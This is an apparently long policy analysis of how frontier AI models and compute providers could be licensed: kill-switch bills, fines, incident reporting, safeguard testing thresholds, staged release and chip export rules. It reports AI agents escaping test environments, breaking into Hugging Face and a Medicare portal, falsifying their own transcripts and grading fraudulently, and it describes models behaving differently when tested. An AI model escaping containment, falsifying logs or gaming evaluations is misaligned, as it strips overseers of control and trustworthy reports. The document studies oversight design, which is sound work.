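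Once the department determines that such an incident has occurred, it can order the provider to act. The provider has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. The order stays in force while the request is pending. The provider can also go to a federal appeals court. Unlike orders under the other bill, these have no expiry date, and this bill does not require the department to state what would end them.

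*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to two recent events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the Commerce Department made "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic.

The bill fits neither event well. Fable 5 had not escaped control, hidden anything or caused deaths or large losses, so there was probably no covered incident to base an order on. The OpenAI case is closer, but the bill excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the break-in happened during a test, and the department could answer that the test ended when the model got out. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government act on a danger before anyone was harmed, this bill mostly applies after something has gone wrong.

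### What $20 million a day would mean to Anthropic

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a provider could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches, such as a late incident report. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 11 per cent of the company's daily revenue.

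Revenue overstates what the company would gain by disobeying, because an order might cover only one model and running that model costs money. Suppose the model brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or $37 million a day, and cost half of that to run. Keeping it on sale would earn the company $18.5 million a day, slightly less than the fine. If the model brought in two-fifths of revenue, the company would gain $37 million a day, more than the fine. The fine is therefore weakest for the most popular models, which a government would most need to be able to stop.

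A large company is unlikely to defy such an order openly, whatever the fine, because the government would notice at once that the model was still running and could ask a court to order compliance. The FRONTIER Act sets a smaller fine, $10 million a day, but also allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs others to. Executives would probably fear prison more than a fine the company could pay. Fines matter more for breaches that officials may never discover, such as letting a shutdown system decay.

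Europe avoids part of this problem by linking fines to a company's size. A fine of three per cent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for any company. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would be roughly $2 billion. The American fine would take more than three months to reach that amount. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

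### Where the proposals stand

Neither House bill is law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the science committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill and get a committee vote that month. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

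If the FRONTIER Act passed, it could weaken existing state laws. It would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" leaves room to argue that a law passed before the federal one survives. Even if states lost their own rules, their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers over breaches of the federal duties.

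Britain has no equivalent statute for frontier developers. A House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* in November 2026, but ministers are free to reject its recommendations. A clause on AI companies proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could create binding duties sooner, because the Bill already contains many of the necessary rules and powers. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would require regulated companies to give notice of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. It would also let ministers direct those companies to act when national security was at risk.

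Those rules suit the theft of model weights or an attack on a data centre. They suit other AI failures less well, because a model can give someone dangerous help while every computer involved is secure and working normally. A clause adding AI developers to the Bill's list of regulated companies would miss those cases unless it also defined a new kind of incident for them to report.

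## Which conditions could govern the deployment of a frontier model?

Proposals to license frontier models predate both House bills. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep its licence, a developer would have had to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. Congress did not enact the framework. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

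Anderljung and colleagues were less committed to licensing. In 2023 they listed it as one option, alongside a supervisor that could punish unsafe conduct but would not approve models in advance. They also proposed that a developer should repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards if significant new information about a model's abilities emerges after release. This standard would work well as a licence condition.

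### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough. He wanted a regulator modelled on the FAA, with releases "blocked or reversed" if a model did not meet high safety standards.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of a model, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, who could publicly disagree with the report.

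A developer could release a model without asking anyone, so this is not quite a licence. A government agency could step in after certain violations, such as a missing report or a finding that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to limit this power, including requiring the agency to go to court first.

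On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed stronger powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block a frontier model's training and internal use as well as its release, under a well-defined procedure. He also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. In *AI*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) reported that Amodei would also have a qualified agency block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety and security. Parekh wrote that this, together with the power to block training, would be "something close to a license to train". OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day asking for shared limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh noted that they named nobody to enforce them.

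Amodei has an interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. That is a good reason to check the conditions for details that would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but it does not make the conditions unsound.

### Six conditions

These proposals and the licences in other industries suggest six conditions for a deployed model. The table applies three of the four tests set out at the start. It leaves out the fourth, whether the activity can carry on without the licence, because the answer for every condition depends mainly on whether anyone can download the weights.

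| Condition | Can the regulator see a breach? | Can the developer comply? | Would the regulator use the sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports with deadlines | Only if someone notices the incident | Yes, once it knows what happened | Yes, a fine for lateness harms no customers |
| Approval for substantial changes | Yes, if it can compare versions | Yes, but approval may be slow | Probably, because the old version keeps running |
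| Minimum safeguard performance | Yes, by testing through ordinary accounts | Usually, though new attacks may outpace repairs | Probably, if restrictions rise in steps |
| Staged release | Yes, from access records | Yes | Yes, the next group of users just waits |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Only through drills | Yes, at some cost | Yes for a failed drill |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, evaluators can report a refusal | Yes | Uncertain if the dispute is about trade secrets |

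### Incident reports with deadlines

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much depends on when a deadline starts. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

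| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
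| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

If companies had to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, as in California's law and Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's report would have come two weeks earlier. A 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward by almost four weeks. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI also emailed the report to an inbox for tips from the public, and it took more than a week to reach the officials responsible for national cyber security. A licence should therefore name a contact who is on duty at all hours.

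OpenAI might not have had to report the breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that California's law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic's proposed definition has the same limit, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach either. In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to regulators but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The EU's definition of a serious incident is unclear enough that a company could believe it had no duty to report the May incident.

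The institute recommends a list of observable events that developers must report whether or not anyone is harmed, such as a model getting past its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. A company can establish whether either happened, but would find it much harder to decide whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is part of California's current test. The institute would add a general duty to report near misses that the developer considers important.

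The regulator needs the original records to check a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools an agent used. In the Hugging Face break-in, some agents falsified their own transcripts, so a company also needs to keep its logs where its agents cannot alter them.

The most likely reason for this condition to fail is that the company does not know what its models have done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, and had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from model evaluations and reinforcement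 learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour.

Heavy penalties for the incidents themselves could make this worse, because a company that looks less hard will find fewer incidents to report. A better condition would require a reasonable system for detecting incidents, punish concealment and lateness, and treat prompt reporters leniently, as happens in aviation. OpenAI made its 19 disclosures under a voluntary policy that it could abandon, described in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Australia now plans to make rapid notification compulsory, with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the duty would cover behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, which is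 much broader than California's definition.

### Approval for substantial changes

A developer can change what a model does without retraining it, by connecting new tools, rewriting the model's standing instructions, letting it work longer on each task or loosening a classifier. A licence condition that applied only to new weights would not cover these changes.

Anthropic's framework contains a more useful trigger. It would require a developer to publish a new safety document if a model was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the developer had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A licence could require approval, rather than only publication, at the same point. To judge whether a change was material, the regulator would need results from the same tests on the old and new versions, and access to both so that it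 could repeat some of them.

Developers could get round this condition by making many small changes. Suppose a licence requires approval for any update that lowers the share of dangerous requests a model blocks by more than three percentage points. Four updates that each lowered it by two points would take it from 98 per cent to 90 without any approval. Each update should therefore be compared with the last version the regulator approved, so that the second would need permission. American nuclear operators also judge most of their own changes, and this can miss problems, as it did with the steam generators at San Onofre.

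The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

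An understaffed regulator will approve almost everything if its silence counts as approval, and will hold up harmless improvements if its silence counts as refusal. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer offer the new version to a limited group until the regulator decides. Urgent security repairs should need only a report afterwards, because waiting for approval would leave a known weakness open.

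### A minimum performance for safeguards

A licence could require safeguards to achieve a set result in tests, such as blocking 95 per cent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic has voluntarily taken a similar step by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A licence would add a numerical threshold, an outside tester and a consequence for failing the test.

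The number needs care. A safeguard that blocks 95 per cent of attempts sounds strong, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or 92 per cent. With a 99 per cent block rate, the figure would still be about 39 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and once an attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it. The regulator should therefore also measure how long a skilled team needs to find a reusable method. It should count harmless requests that the safeguard blocks too, since a developer could meet any target by making the model refuse almost everything.

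A developer would prove that its safeguards work by passing a test it could not prepare for. The most likely failure is a safeguard that blocks the attacks in the test but few others, as may have happened with the classifier that Anthropic trained against Amazon's technique.

### A sample condition

All the numbers in this draft are illustrative.

1. **Standard.** In each listed category of dangerous request, the holder's safeguards must block at least 95 per cent of test attempts. They must block no more than 2 per cent of a comparable set of harmless requests, except while a restriction under paragraph 5 is in force.
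2. **Testing.** Every month, a tester whom the regulator chooses and pays must make at least 1,000 attempts in each category, through ordinary customer accounts and on dates the holder does not know. The holder must run its own test within 24 hours of learning of a new way round a safeguard.
3. **Notice.** Within 24 hours of obtaining a result that misses the standard, the holder must send the regulator the result, the affected versions, the full test logs and any evidence of actual misuse.
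4. **Repair.** Within 72 hours of obtaining the result, the holder must meet the standard again in a new test, using attempts that its engineers have not seen.
5. **Restriction.** If the holder has not done so, it must block the whole affected subject for customers whose identity it has not verified. After 7 days from the original result, it must block the subject for everyone except customers the regulator has approved. After 14 days, it must withdraw the version and offer the most recent version that meets the standard.
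6. **Urgent cases.** If the safeguards block less than 80 per cent of attempts, the holder must apply the first restriction within 4 hours.
7. **Ending a restriction.** A restriction ends when the holder meets the standard in a new test. The regulator must confirm or reject the result within two working days.
8. **Breach.** A holder that misses a time limit must pay all the revenue the model earns until it complies. An unexplained gap in the logs is a separate breach.

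Suppose a tester's result of 91 per cent for cyberattacks reaches the developer at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to notify the regulator and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to fix the safeguard. If the developer misses the Thursday deadline, unverified customers lose help with all cyber security questions, including harmless ones. The following Monday, only approved customers keep that help, and a week later the whole version is withdrawn. Until then, customers without approval can still use the model for other subjects, and businesses have up to two weeks to prepare to change versions.

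In a test of 1,000 attempts, a safeguard that truly blocks 95 per cent of attempts would, by chance, score below 95 per cent nearly half the time, whereas one that blocks 97 per cent would almost never do so. A sensible developer would therefore aim well above the minimum.

The repair deadline may be too short. The US controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the company used part of that time to train a new classifier. The draft allows for this, because a late repair leads to a narrow restriction instead of immediate withdrawal. The deadline also gives the developer a reason to avoid testing its own safeguards, since a bad result starts the repair period, so the regulator's monthly test must be mandatory.

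### Why a good test result may not last

A test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and users will think of others. Users may also connect the model to tools the testers did not use, or leave it working for days on a task that the test cut off after an hour. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

The grading can be wrong too. Developers often use one AI model to grade another. Forlini describes an OpenAI agent that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model grading it did not consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of the agent's answers correct. In October another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings. If a grader rewards successful cheating during training, the model being trained may learn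 to cheat more. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that this happened before the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI found some problems only by letting people use a model. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi discusses a model that OpenAI had trained to work for long periods without giving up. The model sometimes tried to break out of its test environment when the environment's limits got in its way. Because OpenAI had deployed the model to a limited group and was monitoring it, the company could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and restore access.

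### Staged release

A licence might allow a developer to release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few hundred outside testers, then to verified businesses and finally to the public. California's driverless car permits follow a similar order. At each stage the regulator would need records of who had access, how much they used the model and what went wrong, and would judge those records against criteria it had set beforehand.

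A small trial can miss a rare fault. If a model completes 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 30,000 serious incidents a day. Early users also tend to be cooperative, so the regulator learns little from a trial about how criminals would use the model. The regulator should therefore limit how quickly the number of users grows, and keep the power to stop that growth.

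Staged release will probably fail because developers are impatient. A developer loses sales at each stage, and Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the criteria for moving to the next stage are vague, every model will advance on a fixed schedule. Applying the condition to every frontier developer would remove some of the pressure to rush, since nobody would gain by skipping a stage.

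### A rehearsed ability to restrict, roll back or shut down

A developer needs ways to restrict a model without switching it off, such as disabling one tool, blocking one subject or moving customers to an earlier version. In June, a government wanted Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic could not because nobody had built that restriction. A licence should list the restrictions the developer must be able to apply and set a maximum time for each.

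The regulator would need to see that the developer can shut the model down. It could order the developer, without warning, to move a random 1 per cent of traffic to the previous version, and time how long the change takes. Cloud companies that serve the model would have to take part, because a shutdown that left their copies running would be incomplete. The drill should also include agents that are in the middle of a task, such as making a payment.

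A drill that the developer can plan for is weak evidence that a rollback would work, and small drills may miss problems that appear only when all customers change version at once. To save money, the developer may well also stop reserving enough chips to run the earlier version for all of them. The rollback would then work in small drills but fail in a real emergency. The regulator should therefore check the reserved capacity as well as the switch to the earlier version.

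### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants outside evaluators to have "roughly employee-like access" to a developer's safety practices. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. Evaluators with this access could see failed tests, internal disagreements and decisions to postpone a repair that a formal report might omit.

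Evaluators should send the regulator a record, directly, of what they asked for, what they received and how long it took, so that the regulator can judge whether their access is real. They also need to be allowed to report concerns without the company's approval. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism of the company, including its treatment of them.

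Evaluators with access to a system may still not understand what they see, just as inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw rust and did not realise what it meant. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before they can join the developer would help. So would paying them from a common fund, because auditors in India under-reported pollution when the factories they audited paid them. Anthropic also suggests pooled funding and random assignment, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

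The Institute for Security and Technology points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Even ten full-time evaluators at each company would require only 50 people, although governments would struggle to match the salaries that AI developers pay.

### Weights that nobody can recall

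Five of these six conditions lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights. The exception is reporting, because the developer can still report incidents it hears about.

The best approach is to make publishing the weights the last stage of release, with the strictest conditions. A developer would first serve the model from its own computers for some months, during which it could still withdraw the model. Testers would then try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model, as anyone who downloaded the weights could, and the regulator would assess the retrained version. If that version could give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer could keep selling access to the model but could not publish the weights.

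This protects only against models from developers that need the licence. Weights can also come from abroad or be stolen, which is why Anthropic's framework includes security duties for closed models. Open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a licence can probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. The delay is still useful if governments use it to prepare for attacks. The second half of Anthropic's framework proposes ways to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the attacker's model came from.

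### Dangerous use before deployment

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against licensing deployment alone. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. A regulator that first examined models at launch would have missed both systems.

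A licence can cover the developer instead of each product, so that the duties to report incidents and give evaluators access apply from the start of training, and to models that never go on sale. The institute similarly recommends that California require reports about any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whether or not it has released them. That requirement would also cover models that become dangerous with less computing power than the law's threshold.

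Breaches would be harder to detect because outside testers don't have accounts on internal models. The regulator would have to rely on evaluators, employees and logs. It would also have more influence over research, which is a drawback if officials are slow or biased. A moderate version would let developers train and test freely but require approval before a new model could work unsupervised with internet access. OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, so such a rule is evidently workable.

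Some internal risks come from using a model for research to build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for such research. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had waited the full 14 days, so evaluators inside it would again have to check.

### Customers who depend on the model

A regulator may hesitate to restrict a model that hospitals, banks or government offices use every day. The June shutdown of Anthropic's two new models was easier because customers could return to its older ones, and few businesses could have come to rely on models released only three days earlier. A model that had been in service for a year would be much harder to withdraw.

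Narrow restrictions are the best way to limit disruption to customers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes loses nothing if the developer blocks help with cyberattacks. If the developer has to withdraw the whole version, it should already have an approved earlier version ready to serve. Customers' software may work differently with that version, so the licence could require the developer to let customers test their software with it regularly.

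An earlier version may share the fault, especially if the developer built both from the same underlying model. The most critical customers therefore need a backup from another company, or a way to work without AI for a few days. The developer's licence cannot impose that on a hospital, but it can require the developer to tell the regulator which essential services use the model and whether they have tested a substitute. Rivals may also lack the spare chips to take on all of a large developer's customers at once, much as no energy supplier could easily absorb Bulb's. A regulator that learned this only when it wanted to withdraw a model would probably leave the model running.

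## Which conditions could govern companies that supply computing power?

A compute provider can stop a model even if the developer refuses to, because the model cannot run without chips. There are few large providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold well over half of the cloud market, and a smaller group of specialists rents out AI chips. Their biggest data centres cost billions of dollars and cannot move to another country when the rules change. A provider can also disable one customer's account without interrupting service to the others.

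Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that people can copy data and algorithms freely but cannot copy a chip, and that a handful of companies design and make the best ones. In 2023 advanced AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, so rules for them would affect almost no other computing.

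### What a provider can see

A provider knows who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also measure the electricity those chips use and the traffic between them. These measurements are often enough to guess what kind of work the chips are doing. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks while they constantly exchange data. A public chatbot is busier by day than at night, and its chips work in small, separate groups.

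A computing provider usually cannot see what a customer's model is for. Contracts keep customers' files private, and some chips now encrypt a customer's work so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs a pathogen could use the same chips for the same number of hours. A provider sees more when it serves a model itself, as Amazon does with Anthropic's, but a customer that rents bare machines can run anything on them. Conditions on providers should therefore depend on who the customer is and how much computing it uses, because a provider can check both.

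### The arithmetic of a reporting threshold

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California's SB 53 also uses. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The training run then needs

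10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. On 30,000 chips, that takes some 96 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to nearly $140 million. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. No provider could overlook such a customer.

The provider would still have to estimate the number of operations, because it bills by the chip-hour. A customer whose chips ran at 20 per cent of their top speed would pay the same as one whose chips ran at 40 per cent, but would get half as much training done. The safest rule is to assume full speed, which would trigger a report at 28 million chip-hours, and to let the customer show that it performed fewer operations. The number of hours that triggers a report also has to depend on the type of chip, because one that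 is two and a half times as fast would reach the threshold in 11 million hours.

A threshold based only on cluster size can miss a large training run. Biden's order also required reports of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. The 30,000 chips in the example can perform only 3 × 10^19, so the order would not have required a report of the cluster, although the developer would still have had to report the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

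### Small jobs and split ones

Running a finished model is much harder to detect than training one. A criminal group could rent a server with eight chips for about $400 a day and run some very capable open-weight models on it. That server would take almost 400 years to use 28 million chip-hours. A popular chatbot, however, uses so many chips that its computing provider would report it constantly, even though nothing unusual was happening. Reinforcement learning makes training and public use even harder to tell apart, because a model being trained this way also spends much of its time producing answers.

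A developer could also hide a training run by dividing it among providers. If it used ten, each would supply 7 million chip-hours, well below the trigger. The run would probably take longer because data moves far more slowly between sites than within one, but newer training methods exchange data less often.

If the trigger were lowered so that providers had to report any customer that used more than 1 million chip-hours in 100 days (about 420 chips running constantly), the developer would have to split its work among about 70 providers to avoid every report. But the regulator could add up the reports only if the developer used the same identity with every provider. The regulator would also receive reports about universities, drug companies and film studios.

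### Four possible conditions

| Condition | Works best against | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Customers that a government has barred | Shell companies and resellers |
| Reports of large workloads | Large training runs | Splitting the work among providers |
| Suspension on order | Work that the regulator has already identified | Moving to another provider |
| No service to unlicensed models | Models that the provider serves itself | Running the model privately on rented machines |

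A know-your-customer check has to establish who ultimately owns the customer, since anyone can register a company with a harmless name. Resellers need to make the same checks, or a barred customer will rent from one of them. A licence could require more evidence as a customer's use grows, because full checks make sense for a company that spends $2 million but not for a student who spends $50. This would do little about dangerous work that needs only a few chips.

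A duty to report large workloads is the most promising condition, because it relies on numbers the provider already records for billing. The regulator can check those numbers against electricity use and chip purchases. A provider may not want to ask awkward questions of a customer worth $140 million, so the duty should begin at a fixed number of chip-hours rather than when the provider becomes suspicious.

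A regulator would probably be willing to suspend a training run, because the public does not depend on an unfinished model and developers regularly save their progress, so they can resume later. But a developer may use several providers, so the regulator would have to order all of them to act together. Each provider should preserve the customer's files when it cuts off access, because investigators may need them.

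Providers should not decide which developers deserve suspension. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells its own AI models, so it has reasons to be too lenient with some developers and too harsh with others.

Computing providers would find it difficult to comply with a ban on serving unlicensed models. They could compare files with a list of banned ones, but a tiny change to the weights would make a banned file look new, and encryption would hide its contents. A better condition would bar providers from renting more than a set number of chips to any AI developer without a licence.

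If a provider broke these conditions, the regulator could stop it from installing more AI chips until it complied, much as the FAA capped Boeing's production.

### The cloud rule that stalled

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule with three of these four conditions. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, explained that the department could also have blocked or restricted a customer's access.

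The identity checks applied to foreign customers (Justia, 2024). An American company training an equally dangerous model would not have triggered a report. The reporting duty also depended on what the provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that knowledge included awareness of "a high probability", so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. But the provider would still have had to judge what a model might be able to do, which is much harder than counting chip-hours.

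Cloud companies fiercely opposed the rule, arguing that it would be very expensive and that sophisticated attackers would defeat it with fake identities, according to The Record, a cyber security news site. The objection about fake identities is right about small customers who need only a few machines. It is weaker for large training runs, because a company spending tens of millions of dollars needs bank accounts, contracts and staff, which are harder to fake than a passport.

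The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*. Two years later the rule had not taken effect, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal.

Congress has considered narrower measures. The House's January 2026 Remote Access Security Act would cover foreigners' use of chips through the cloud, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The Cloud Security Act, introduced that June, would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider would have little reason to report a suspicious customer it profits from.

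### Conditions attached to chips

Export licences for chips have gone further than cloud rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for one of them, Nvidia's H200. The conditions included independent testing in the United States, a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, and checks by the Chinese buyer on who could use the chips remotely. Officials can verify the first two before a chip leaves the country, but the third depends on a buyer they cannot easily inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

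In 2024 the department also created a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance. An approved site could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but had to disclose its customers, meet security standards and accept inspections. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide and added stricter security duties for some approved sites. The department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, so those duties had little effect. A separate draft rule, with licensing tiers based on a project's planned computing capacity, disappeared from the government's tracking system in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

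On 19 November 2026 the department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and introduced a control on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone exporting advanced chips to have a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

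*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that until then data centres could rent chips to customers in countries that could not legally buy them.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26-operation run described above. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than a reporting threshold for frontier training would. The department counts linked data centres together to stop operators from dividing a customer's work among nearby buildings, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

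The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia bought 2,000 chips to serve local banks and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for the new use. This works much like a licence condition, although the data centre has no operating licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would limit a data centre's growth without cutting off its existing customers.

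One obvious weakness of the rule is that it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A provider would often have to take the customer's word that the exemption applies, because a company could use the same chips for recommendations and, at other times, for training a general-purpose model.

### Smuggled servers

Chips are easier to control than software, but people still smuggle them on a large scale. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea does not prove the case against the others. At an assumed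 price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, more than twice as many as the training run in the example needs.

In a separate case, authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over the alleged smuggling of more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes several alleged methods, including the use of apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and stops in Southeast Asia. In response, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment.

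These cases are good evidence that paperwork at the point of sale does not keep chips where they are supposed to be. They are much weaker evidence of how common smuggling is, because nobody knows how many shipments the authorities missed. Enforcement was also slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges, long enough to train several generations of models.

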